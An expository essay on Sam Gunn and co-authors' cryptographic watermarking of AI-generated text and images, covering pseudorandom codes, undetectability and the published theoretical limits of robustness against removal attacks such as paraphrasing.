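# Sam Gunn on what AI watermarking can and cannot achieve

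## Sam Gunn's work and the position it supports

Sam Gunn is a cryptographer who, with several co-authors, works on watermarks for AI-generated content. A watermark here is a hidden signal added to a model's output during generation, which a detector with a secret key can find afterwards. Gunn's papers support the position that a watermark can leave the quality of the output untouched and survive a limited amount of editing, but cannot survive every attack. It can still be useful, because many people will never attack it. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a fourteen-author survey of the field, call watermarking "not a silver bullet" but defend even marks that are easy to remove, because most users probably won't bother to remove them and some uses, such as keeping AI images out of training data, give people little reason to.

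Gunn was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin and then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, according to Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk from October 2025. (Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI and comes up again below.) Berkeley is the address Gunn gives on the watermarking papers from 2023 to December 2025. Much of Gunn's other research is on quantum computing, including a 2019 paper with Aaronson. The watermarking papers, in order:

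- May 2023: Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, defined a watermark that no efficient test can notice without the key, and built one for text.
- February 2024: Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced the codes that let such a watermark survive some editing.
- October 2024: Gunn, Zhao and Song, in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, carried the method over to images.
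- November 2024: Omar Alrabiah, Prabhanjan Ananth, Miranda Christ, Yevgeniy Dodis and Gunn, in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, strengthened the codes against an attacker who can query both the marked model and the detector.
- November 2024: Zhao and colleagues published the survey.
- June 2025: Sanjam Garg, Gunn and Mingyuan Wang, in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, showed that many standard cryptographic tools cannot produce these codes by themselves.
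- December 2025: Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, with Gunn, Ankur Moitra and Daniel Wichs among the authors, built codes that tolerate insertions and deletions too, on the strength of a new and unproven assumption.

All of this work is joint, so the position is too. No solo essay, thesis or interview by Gunn on the subject appears to be public. The sources closest to Gunn's own account are a set of talk slides for the 2023 paper, on which Christ, Gunn and Zamir thank "Sam" for making them, and some slides by Gunn and colleagues on the image watermark. Christ discussed the same papers in an interview on the podcast Zero Knowledge.

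### How a model picks its words, and where a key fits in

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has 100,277 tokens for GPT-4. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce many different answers. The watermarks in Gunn's papers on text keep the probabilities the same and change only the source of the randomness.

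Suppose there are two tokens, 0 and 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.7. (This simplification loses no generality, since Christ and colleagues write each GPT-4 token as a string of about 17 bits and treat every bit as a separate choice.) The software picks a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if u is at most 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. Normally it then discards u.

The company can prepare a long secret list of such numbers, called the key, with one number for each position in the text, and give the detector a copy. A user who has never seen the key still gets a 1 seven times out of ten. But the text is now correlated with the key, because the 1s tend to fall where u is small and the 0s where u is large.

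The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, like a teacher checking an essay, and without the prompt nobody can recompute that 0.7. An earlier method for hiding messages in model output, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, required the decoder to know the probabilities, and Christ and colleagues call that unrealistic for watermarking. Their own detector instead computes a score by adding ln(1/u) for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1−u)) for every 0. If the text is unrelated to the key, each bit adds 1 on average. If the bits were chosen using the key, the average rises by ln 2 times the entropy of the choice in bits, so it is about 1.61 for a 70/30 choice and stays at 1 when the model is certain of the next bit. Across 100 bits with 70/30 odds, an unrelated text scores around 100, give or take 10, and a marked text around 161.

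### Aaronson's scheme and what the 2023 paper added

A fixed list works for a single answer but not for a company that serves millions of them, because every answer would start from the same first number and the openings would all be biased in the same way.

Aaronson developed a solution to this at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, around the time of the lecture Aaronson published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The scheme replaces the list with a pseudorandom function, a keyed formula whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers without the key. The function takes a short run of tokens from the text itself as input, and its output replaces the random draw, so anyone with the text and the key can recompute the numbers later. Around August 2026, a reader of Aaronson's blog asked how detection could work without the prompt. Aaronson answered in *Anthropic’s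 LLM watermarking* that this was more or less the main technical problem the scheme had solved. Anthropic's current watermark for Claude derives from Aaronson's scheme through Google's SynthID.

The scheme's weakness is repetition. Aaronson never published a paper on it, so Christ and colleagues relied on a blog post, but as they understood it, the guarantee held only while no two outputs shared a run of tokens of a certain length. Suppose a user asks for a thousand answers that all begin "The capital of my imaginary country is". An ordinary model would come up with many names. If the random numbers depend only on the key and those last few words, the same name comes out every time, and the user can tell that the model is not sampling normally.

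So Christ, Gunn and Zamir needed a starting value, a seed, that would be different for every answer and that the detector could still recover. Writing the seed into the text is no solution, since readers would see it. Their trick is to use the opening of the answer as the seed:

1. The software draws the first stretch of text with real randomness and no watermark, and keeps a running total of how improbable its choices have been.
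2. Once the total passes a threshold, that stretch becomes the seed.
3. From there on, the pseudorandom function takes the key, the seed and the position in the text, and its output decides each draw.

Two answers will practically never share a seed, because the stretch of text used as the seed has to be improbable enough. The detector isn't given the point where that stretch ended, so it tries every possible end point and flags the text if the remainder scores unusually high for any of them. In a sample essay on the slides, about music and mathematics, the seed is the opening text up to the point where its improbability reaches 40 bits. A second version of the scheme keeps renewing the seed as the text goes on, so the detector can work from a long enough excerpt instead of the whole answer.

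Compared with 2022, the user can now send any prompts, as many as their resources allow, and choose each one after seeing the previous answer. Aaronson says the three "substantially improved my scheme".

### Empirical entropy

The running total in step 1 is called empirical entropy. The empirical entropy of an answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would give exactly that answer. Less formally, it's the number of random bits that went into producing the answer.

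The slides give an example run of thirteen tokens. The model assigned the first six a probability of 1, and the other seven 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of the whole run is the product of these, about 0.001, or one in 992. The base-2 logarithm of 992 is just under 10, so the run holds about 10 bits. The first six tokens contribute nothing, while the token with probability 0.1 contributes 3.3 bits, a third of the total.

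Ordinary text has little entropy. Christ, Golowich and colleagues estimate about one bit per word, so a 40-bit seed uses up about forty words before any marking starts. Code has more entropy than one might expect. Aaronson points to variable names, whitespace and the free choice between c=a+b and c=b+a.

The extreme case is a prompt with only one right answer. If a user tells a model to repeat a given sentence, every token has a probability of 1 and the empirical entropy is zero, so a watermark has no choices to steer. The software could change the sentence to fit a mark in, but then the model would fail to do what the user asked. Or the detector could count the unchanged sentence as marked, but then it would also flag the same sentence when a person typed it. Mantri and Wang (2026) describe the same dilemma in *Lecture 7*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, and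 they favour quality by not requiring detection in such cases. That seems clearly right to me.

The problem extends above zero bits. Christ and colleagues proved that if a scheme marks answers of t bits or less with any regularity, someone without the key can detect the watermark, using a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. That person can ask the same question repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears with how often the unmarked model gives it. At 10 bits there are at most 1,024 such answers, so any difference in frequency soon shows.

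They also explain why the measure has to be the entropy of the actual answer rather than the model's average. Suppose a model returns an empty answer 99% of the time and a random string of 10,000 bits otherwise. Its average entropy is high, at about 100 bits, but 99% of its answers have no room for a watermark.

### Four demands on a watermark

A watermark should not reduce the quality of the model's output. Gunn's slides describe a simple scheme that fails this requirement. It randomly splits the dictionary into a green list and a red list and makes the model use green words more often, so that a detector can find the mark by counting them. But if "banana" lands on the red list, the model becomes less likely to mention bananas. The strongest form of the requirement is undetectability, the property in the title of the 2023 paper. If no efficient test can tell the marked model from the original,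 then no efficient test of quality can either.

**Few false positives.** The detector should almost never flag content that someone made without the key. Zhao and colleagues state this for any fixed piece of content, with the probability taken over the random choice of key, so no style or subject puts a writer at greater risk. The green list can fail this test too, since someone who often writes about bagels may be mistaken for a machine if "bagel" is green. Detectors that judge by style alone have a worse record. Christ and colleagues cite evidence that these detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often.

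The detector should find the mark in unedited text if the text has enough empirical entropy. In the main 2023 construction, the entropy required grows with the square root of the text's length.

**Robustness.** The mark should survive changes to the content. According to the slides, this is compatible with the first demand because the detector has a key and the user doesn't, even though a signal nobody can notice might seem easy to lose. Robustness is always relative to a stated channel, which is whatever happens to the content between generation and detection. No scheme can be robust to every channel. For example, a channel might replace the text with a page of an old novel, and a detector that flagged that page would violate the second demand. A channel that swaps one word in ten at random is easier to withstand than one in which a determined editor chooses which words to swap.

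## What can be guaranteed: unchanged quality and survival of bounded edits

### Quality guarantees, from weak to strong

The weakest sense of "unchanged quality" is low distortion, where the watermark shifts the model's probabilities only slightly at each token. Green lists work this way. Zhao and colleagues consider low distortion a fairly weak property because small shifts add up over a long answer or many answers.

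A distortion-free watermark, an idea from Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, gives a single answer exactly the same distribution as an answer from the original model, but the guarantee doesn't cover two answers taken together. In the extreme case, a company could fix the model's random numbers permanently. Each answer would look ordinary on its own, but anyone who asked the same question twice would get the same answer. Gunn and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Gaussian Shading, an image watermark whose inventors had proved it lossless for one image at a time. In their Gaussian Shading samples of a red rose breaking out of a cube of ice, the flower is always in the same place.

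Undetectability covers any number of answers. Christ and colleagues defined it in 2023 through a kind of game. A testing program D can send any prompts it likes to two boxes. The first box always holds the original model (Model). The second holds either the original again or the watermarked model (Wat), and D outputs a 1 or a 0 as its guess. The watermark is undetectable if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

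Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat) = 1] ≤ negl(λ) in absolute value.

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. So D's guesses are practically the same whichever model is in the second box.

Requiring that the watermark be undetectable without the key protects quality, because any efficient program that scored the marked model lower than the unmarked one could also detect the watermark. The guarantee covers even scores that nobody has thought of yet. It holds even if the company later publishes the key, as long as the score doesn't use the key.

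Christ and Gunn admit that watermarking may not strictly need such a strong property, since some noticeable changes might be harmless, but they argue that nobody can check this for every use of a model. Gunn and colleagues add that a company that has spent over $100 million training a model probably won't accept any observable change in its behaviour. Google settled for a weaker standard with SynthID, asking people to rate the answers for grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality.

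### Why seeded watermarks break easily

The 2023 scheme is undetectable, but it is fragile because its seed is part of the text and a pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs when any part of its input changes. If an editor replaces one word of the seed, the detector computes the wrong numbers for the whole block after it, which then scores like unmarked text. The version that keeps renewing the seed limits the damage to that block. But if each seed takes up about forty words, changing every fortieth word alters every seed.

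Edits would be less likely to damage a shorter seed, but the seed would be easier to notice. Christ and Gunn show this with a simplified code in which each bit is a keyed function of the ℓ bits before it. The code tolerates an error rate well below 1/ℓ, and the same run of ℓ bits starts to recur after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) strings, which reveals the pattern. With ℓ = 40, repeats start after about a million strings, but if an editor flips 10% of the bits, only about one run in 75 survives together with the bit it determines. With ℓ = 4, 59% survive, but repeats start after about four strings.

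In the well-known emoji attack, the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis, so that no run of tokens the model wrote remains intact. Christ and Gunn say that seeded schemes can easily handle this if the emojis come at regular intervals, but they know of no fix if the user asks for them at random places.

Kuditipudi and colleagues took the opposite approach and reused the same random string for every answer. The detector compares the text directly with that string, so a changed word affects little beyond its own position. But as with a fixed list, all the answers are biased in the same way. A company can store many strings and pick one at random each time, but then the detector has to try them all. Any set of strings small enough for the detector to search in a reasonable time is also small enough for a patient user to notice the repeats.

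### How a pseudorandom code avoids the choice

Christ and Gunn solve this by using a new string for every answer and hiding the same pattern in all the strings. The detector checks for the pattern, so it doesn't need the particular string the software used.

1. The company draws a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in a string of bits, and says whether the bits at those positions must add up to an even or an odd number.
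2. For each answer, the software draws a fresh random string that passes all the checks, then flips a small share of its bits at random. The result is the codeword.
3. The model writes its answer with each bit of text leaning towards the matching bit of the codeword.
4. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of some codeword and counts how many checks it passes. Text written without the key should pass about half.

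The random flips in step 2 are there to keep the pattern secret. Without them, anyone who collected enough codewords could work out the pattern by solving linear equations. The flips turn that task into a version of Learning Parity with Noise, which cryptographers widely believe to be hard. The proof needs either a strong form of this hardness assumption or the ordinary form plus a second assumption, called planted XOR.

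In step 3, suppose the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.7. If the codeword bit is 1, the software writes a 1. If the codeword bit is 0, it writes a 1 with probability 0.4. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips to anyone without the key, so a 1 appears with probability (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the same as the model's probability. The text matches the codeword 80% of the time. It would match every time at 50/50 odds, but only half the time if the model were certain of the next bit, so predictable text looks like heavily edited text to the detector.

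A check can survive some damage to the pattern. If it covers t bits and each bit flips with probability p, the check still holds when an even number of its bits flip, which happens with probability (1 + (1−2p)^t)/2. With three bits and p = 0.1, the probability is 0.756, the sum of the probabilities that no bit flips (0.729) and that exactly two do (0.027). The table shows how many checks out of 1,000 a marked text should pass.

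| Share of bits flipped | Checks on 3 bits | Checks on 7 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 756 | 605 |
| 20% | 608 | 514 |
| 30% | 532 | 501 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

Unmarked text passes about 500, give or take 16. A detector that flags anything from 550 upwards would raise a false alarm about once in a thousand texts. With three-bit checks it would practically never miss a marked text with 10% of its bits flipped, but at 30% it would catch only about 13% of them. More checks help: with 10,000, the expected count at 30% is 5,320, against 5,000 give or take 50 for unmarked text. At 50% no number of checks is enough. (These figures treat the checks as independent and ignore the flips built into the codeword.)

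The model's mismatches reduce this margin. If all the choices in a text are 70/30, 20% of its bits differ from the codeword before any editing. An editor who then flips 10% of the bits brings the total to 26%, and the expected count for three-bit checks is about 555, compared with 756 if the model had introduced no mismatches.

Larger checks are more fragile, as the right-hand column shows, but they are also harder to find. Someone without the key can try every combination of positions and test, across many outputs, whether the bits there add up to an even number suspiciously often. If the checks stay at a fixed size, this search takes only polynomial time. Christ and Gunn therefore let the size grow with the logarithm of the string's length n, which is about the largest size at which detection still works. The search then takes around n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but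 far less than exponential.

### Which edits the proofs cover

Christ and Gunn proved that the code itself can still be detected after substitutions at any constant rate below one half. The editor may choose which bits to flip, provided the choice doesn't depend on the key. Detection can't be guaranteed at a rate of one half, because the text is then no closer to the codeword than a random string would be.

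The guarantee for text is weaker because the substitutions must be random. If the text has enough entropy, the watermark still survives them at any rate below one half. If the text also seldom repeats words, the watermark survives random deletions at any rate below 100%. In principle, an editor could delete a random 90% of a sufficiently long text and the detector would still find the watermark. The scheme therefore withstands the emoji attack when the emojis are placed at random.

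Deleting a bit moves every later bit up by one place, so the checks use the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn handle this by spreading each codeword bit over a whole block of text bits, which are random except that the majority must equal the codeword bit. A block of 10,000 random bits typically has a surplus of around 100 ones or zeros, so the majority often survives when the block's edges shift a little. This method needs more text because each codeword bit takes up a whole block.

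Unlike the results above, the watermark in the December 2025 paper by Christ and colleagues is guaranteed to survive a person who inserts, deletes and replaces words wherever it does the most harm, as long as the edits affect no more than a constant fraction of the text. This holds even if the editor has the detection key and unlimited computing power. With the earlier codes, a person who had the key could easily find a much smaller set of changes that would remove the mark. A company could therefore give out the new detector without making the watermark any easier to remove.

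The tolerated share of edits is small, though. If each token carries α bits of entropy on average, that share is on the order of α^7, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the entropy divides it by 128. At α = 0.5, the formula gives less than 1%.

The 2025 result also depends on a newer assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. It holds that codewords from an ordinary error-correcting code look random to any efficient test after their positions are shuffled, the symbols at each position are relabeled and random errors are added. Christ and colleagues proved that this follows from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles", and that a small number of such codewords really are close to uniformly random if the code has few symbols. They also showed that leaving out any one of the three scrambling steps can make the construction insecure. This is decent evidence, but there is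 much more for Learning Parity with Noise. In return, the new codes have no known weakness like the n^(log n) search, which works against all the earlier ones.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) handles arbitrary edits under the 2024 assumptions. It uses a known randomised mapping to convert edits into substitutions, but k edits become roughly k² substitutions, so the share of edits its binary codes tolerate shrinks as the text grows. For a string of n bits, that share is 1/n^γ, where γ can be any positive constant. With γ = 0.5, a string of 10,000 bits could take about 100 edits, or 1%, and a string of a million bits about 1,000, or 0.1%. The codes also let anyone embed a mark with a public key, which the 2025 construction doesn't. Building a text watermark that tolerates a constant share of arbitrary edits at realistic entropy,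 on the older assumptions, still seems to be an open problem.

### The test on images

Gunn and colleagues tested a pseudorandom code on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. A codeword from the code sets their signs, and their sizes stay random. To check an image, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then tests the signs, giving more weight to large numbers because their signs are more reliable. The company can choose the false positive rate in advance, and the detector provably won't exceed it for images made without the key.

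The team compared marked and unmarked images on three standard quality scores, using two sets of prompts. Of the nine watermarks, only theirs kept every score within three standard errors of the score for unmarked images. On the second set of prompts, one of the scores, FID (lower is better), was 63.5 for unmarked images, 63.7 for the team's watermark and 69.9 for Gaussian Shading. The team also trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It did no better than chance on new images with their watermark, but it learned to spot every other watermark perfectly.

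With the false positive rate at 1%, the detector found the mark in all unedited images. None of the ten kinds of attack tested, which included blurring, added noise and regeneration with another model, got detection below 99% while keeping the FID score under 70. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 20) reduced detection to 94% but left the images visibly blurry. The watermark could also carry a 512-bit message through many of the attacks, and up to 2,500 bits in images that weren't attacked. But against one attack that exploits knowledge of the model's image encoder, an older watermark called StegaStamp held up better once the damage to the image was large.

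The team acknowledges that most of the robustness results come from checks on just three bits. A search for those checks takes on the order of 16,384², or about 270 million, steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer. Checks on seven bits would raise that to about 10^25 steps, but the team reports only that the detector still works with them on unaltered images. So the experiment showed strong robustness for a watermark that casual users and a standard classifier can't detect but a determined attacker could, not for one that is cryptographically undetectable.

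Researchers still work with the scheme. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026) describes the same method of hiding a codeword in the starting noise.

### The test on open-weight models, and the state of text

All the text watermarks so far depend on the company running the software that picks the tokens. If the company publishes the model's weights, a user can replace that software. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the watermark into the weights instead. They add a small random number to the model's built-in preference for each token in the vocabulary, and the list of these numbers is the key. The detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. This scheme is closer to a green list with varying strengths than to a pseudorandom code,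 and it gives up undetectability.

The experiments used two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, to write stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. Without an attack, the detector found at least 80% of the smaller model's marked texts when the numbers added as a watermark had a standard deviation of 0.5 or more. To remove the mark, the simulated attacker added random noise that was the same size as the watermark, twice as large or five times as large. Another model graded text quality out of 100 and gave unmarked text about 60. With noise of the same size, detection stayed above 80% at the stronger watermark settings. With noise twice as large and the watermark at its strongest, quality fell to 0, while the detector still found at least half of the texts.

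That is a good result, but adding random noise is about the least a competent attacker would try. The proof covers only attackers who change those same token preferences and don't know much about the original model, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the proof also needs around 125 distinct tokens to give a useful guarantee, and most of the test answers had fewer than 100. A later paper, *MarkTune* (2025), still describes methods that edit the weights as requiring either changes to the model's architecture or extensive tuning for limited gains.

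No practical system appears to use pseudorandom codes to watermark text yet. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024), which presents a similar, independently developed way of tying text to a codeword, points out that Christ and Gunn gave no implementation or test results for language models. The 2025 and 2026 papers on edits are also theoretical, and Claude's watermark derives from Aaronson's seeded scheme. The limited entropy of text is probably a large part of the reason. An image model gives the code 16,384 random signs to work with, while a 300-word answer contains only about 300 bits of entropy, and the code has to work within those bits even after the text is edited.

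## Why no watermark survives every attack

### The limit from false positives

If someone replaces a watermarked text with a page from an old novel, a detector with few false positives will rarely flag the page. Zhao and colleagues extend this to any replacement chosen without looking at the model's answer. If the false positive rate is 1%, such a swap removes the watermark at least 99% of the time. Christ and Gunn point out that someone who knows the language well enough could always write a good text without consulting the model.

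This is hardly an attack, but it is why a robustness claim has to name the changes it covers. It also has to state what the person making those changes knows, since someone with the key or access to the detector can sometimes do more damage. Two more general results build on the same fact, and each describes a way to get text that is as good as the model's own but has no statistical connection to the key.

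### Fixing the start of a response

One of these results, Theorem 11 in the 2023 paper by Christ and colleagues, covers every undetectable watermark, assuming users can choose the opening of a response and have the model continue exactly as if it had written that opening itself. A user can then build a text one token at a time by repeatedly requesting a continuation of the text so far and keeping only its first token. The finished text is practically a sample from the unmarked model.

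If a watermark is undetectable, the marked model must choose each next token with nearly the same probabilities as the original model, whatever text came before. Otherwise, anyone could send the same request many times, count the tokens and tell the two models apart. So each token is practically a draw from the original model, and therefore the whole text is too. Such a text has no connection to the key, so the detector will flag it only by mistake. The user also loses no quality.

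With the 2023 watermark, a user who keeps only the first token of each response never gets past the unmarked seed. With a pseudorandom code, the first token is biased towards a codeword, but each request uses a new codeword, so the collected tokens come from thousands of unrelated codewords. A fixed green list would survive this attack, because each first token would still be more likely to be green, but it isn't undetectable.

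The cost comes from sending the text so far with every request. To get the last token of an 8,000-token text, the user has to send the previous 7,999. Over the whole text, this adds up to 8,000 × 7,999 / 2, or about 32 million, prompt tokens. At GPT-4's 2023 price of $0.03 per thousand, those came to $959.88. The 8,000 output tokens cost another $0.48, for a total of $960.36, compared with $0.48 for generating the text in the ordinary way. Prices have changed since then, but wherever a company charges for the full prompt each time, doubling the length of the text still roughly quadruples the cost.

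Christ and Gunn later called this attack "very impractical", which is fair for long texts but less so for short ones. At the same 2023 prices, a 400-token answer would have cost about $2.42 instead of 2.4 cents, which plenty of people would pay.

The assumption about openings is also only partly realistic. In 2023, ChatGPT didn't let users fix the start of a response. OpenAI's Playground, a testing page for developers, allowed it, but Christ and colleagues weren't sure that the model continued with exactly the right probabilities. A user can also ask the model to begin with certain words. A company might block these methods, but a watermark meant to work for every model has to work for models that follow such requests.

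### The argument of "Watermarks in the Sand"

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) claim that strong watermarks, detectable or not, are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the content significantly worse, and weak if it only resists a specified set of changes. Pseudorandom codes give weak watermarks.

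Their starting point is that the attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the marked text. A student who wants to hide the use of a model doesn't need a paraphrase of the model's essay, only another essay that would get the same grade. So they measure success with a quality function, which gives each answer to a prompt a score between 0 and 1. The assumptions are:

- **Quality can be judged.** The attacker can find out the score of any candidate answer, at least up to the level of the model's own answers.
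- **Answers can be changed without making them worse.** The attacker has some way of making random changes that keeps the quality with at least a fixed probability, and enough of these changes in a row can lead from any good answer to any other.

We can picture the good answers to a prompt as points on a map, with a path between any two that differ by one change. The attacker starts at the watermarked answer and follows paths at random, rejecting any change that would make the answer worse than the original.

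If every point can be reached from every other and the walk doesn't run in fixed cycles, then as the walk gets longer, the chance of ending at any given point approaches a value that doesn't depend on the start. That value depends only on the map and on how the attacker makes changes, and neither has anything to do with the key. The final answer is therefore almost independent of the key, like the page from the novel, and the detector flags it no more often than its false positive rate allows, give or take a small error.

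The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attack needs a number of attempted changes at most proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality. In the simpler version of their theorem, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time against a detector with a 10% false positive rate. The rate is this low because this version only assumes that the walk works among answers of at least median quality, and about half of the marked answers may be worse than that. Extending the assumption to weaker answers brings the success rate close to 90%.

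Zhang and colleagues also argue that better models will help the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to the prompt, strict enough that only one good answer is likely to satisfy it. The model then has no choice of answers in which to hide a watermark. But a prompt for a long text has far too many good answers to try in turn, so the model would have to work out which one satisfies the condition. The researchers don't use this method in their attack, and they note that the models of November 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple functions of the kind required.

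Their experiments used 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. A much weaker model proposed the changes, and other models checked the quality. Before the attack, three text watermarks had average detection scores between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above unmarked text. Afterwards, the averages were between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 preferred the original texts by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, although this average only includes texts on which the attack had succeeded. GPT-4 also strongly preferred the marked text to the weaker model's own writing in all 40 comparisons, so the weaker model couldn't have produced text of similar quality alone. The attack also worked on two image watermarks, but Zhang and colleagues call those results preliminary because the model proposing the changes was nearly as good as the watermarked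 models.

### How well the two assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text.

To test whether the result of the walk still depends on where it started, they took two answers to the same prompt, changed one of them many times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the changes had removed every trace of the starting answer, the model could only have guessed. But Llama 3.1 70B got 98.8% of 4,555 tests right, and stronger models got the rest right, even after hundreds of changes.

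To test the judging assumption, they compared automatic judges' verdicts on 795 altered texts with human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so it could make many mistakes over a long walk. On average, the attacks removed the three watermarks tested only 26% of the time, and 10.5% of the time after people threw out the texts that had got worse.

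This is good evidence against the random walk as a practical attack, but weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because an attacker doesn't need to erase every trace of the original text. Every altered text still showed its origin, yet about a quarter had lost the watermark. The judges are also older models, and newer ones are probably better at the task.

In the comments on Aaronson's August 2026 post, a reader called DavidM doubted that small changes can connect all good answers without ever lowering the quality. An essay in favour of a tax and an essay against it may both deserve top marks, but an essay halfway between them would contradict itself, so a walk that rejects bad essays may never get from one to the other. DavidM also noted that the mixing time could be as large as the number of good answers, which for a long text is far too many steps for any computer. In that case the theorem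 would still be true, but the attack would not be efficient in practice.

Zhang and colleagues allow for larger changes than swapping a few words, but a tool that can rewrite a whole essay well is close to being a model that can write one. Christ and Gunn raise the same problem about judging quality. They call the assumptions "quite strong" and say it isn't clear whether there are fast, reliable judges of quality that don't already amount to a full language model. An attacker who has such a model without a watermark can use it to write the essay and doesn't need to remove a watermark.

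Even so, Christ and Gunn accept that, in light of the two results, one can't hope for a watermark that withstands all possible attacks. They give this as their reason for defining robustness against particular classes of attacker. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the lesson of Zhang and colleagues more modestly, saying that any answer from a watermarked model gives the user some help in producing an unwatermarked one. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites Zhang and colleagues' work as an example of attacks that pass content through another model. Aaronson is less critical of the assumptions and calls them "plausible".

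The two theorems differ in most other respects:

| | Christ and colleagues, Theorem 11 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Many requests to the marked model, with control over the opening | One marked answer, a way to judge quality and a way to make changes |
| Watermarks covered | Undetectable ones | All with a low false positive rate |
| Quality of the result | Practically the same as the unmarked model's | At least as high as the marked answer's, if the judge is right |
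| Cost | One request per token; total prompt length grows with the square of the text's length | Depends on the mixing time, which nobody has calculated for real text |

Theorem 11 is narrower than the other result, but its assumption is easier to check and the resources its attack needs are known. It is the more solid of the two results for Gunn's own watermarks.

### Paraphrase, translation and the bound on edits

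This is consistent with the guarantees for pseudorandom codes, which hold only up to a certain amount of editing. A paraphrase can easily exceed that amount. "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much" and "Members voted the plan down over its price" mean nearly the same thing, but the only word they share is "the".

Suppose a paraphrase replaces 90% of the words in a text whose choices were all 70/30. An unrelated word agrees with the codeword on about half of its bits, so about 47% of all the bits are now wrong. Because that is still below half, the watermark could in theory be detected in a long enough text. But with three-bit checks, the detector would need roughly 200 million of them to be confident. A code can't have more independent checks than bits, so the text would need at least that many bits, and a 300-word answer has only several thousand. The paraphrase would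 also move the surviving words around, making detection even harder.

Translation goes further and replaces nearly every word. Christ and colleagues noted in 2023 that this could hurt the text's quality, depending on the translation tool and how well the model knows the other language. Aaronson now lists translating between English and French, and paraphrasing with an open model, among the simple ways to remove watermarks like Claude's.

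Recent measurements confirm that ordinary paraphrasing can hide a watermark from its detector. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a text watermark based partly on green lists. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector found only 34.9% of them for one model and 57.0% for another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), they scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. However, *SemTrace* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some of the signal survived moderate rewriting when the detector had enough text.

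In a regeneration attack, another AI model produces the content again. Paraphrasing does this to text, but images can be regenerated too, and the image watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song tested in 2024 held up much better. A regenerated image usually keeps the original's layout, so the detector can still recover much of the starting noise that carries the mark. Zhao and colleagues describe such watermarks as essentially semantic, meaning they are tied more to what the picture shows than to its exact pixels.

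### Marking meaning instead of wording

The main defense against paraphrasing is a semantic watermark, which depends on a sentence's meaning rather than its exact words. Semantic watermarks use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. In SemStamp, an early example, the key divides the space of possible meanings into allowed and forbidden regions. The software drafts a sentence, checks which region it falls in, and tries again until it gets an allowed one. The detector counts how many sentences fall in allowed regions. A paraphrased sentence has different words but should fall near the original, usually in the same region.

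All this drafting takes time, and *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) notes that semantic methods typically require extra computation, lower text quality or both. Early versions also chose the allowed regions for each sentence based on the sentence before it. *AliMark* (2026) showed that automatic paraphrasers often split or merge sentences, which can break such schemes completely. Its method treats the marks as a sequence of bits and realigns it before checking it. *SemField*, by Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), combines the signals from all the sentences regardless of their order, and reports better results than 12 recent watermarks on three models.

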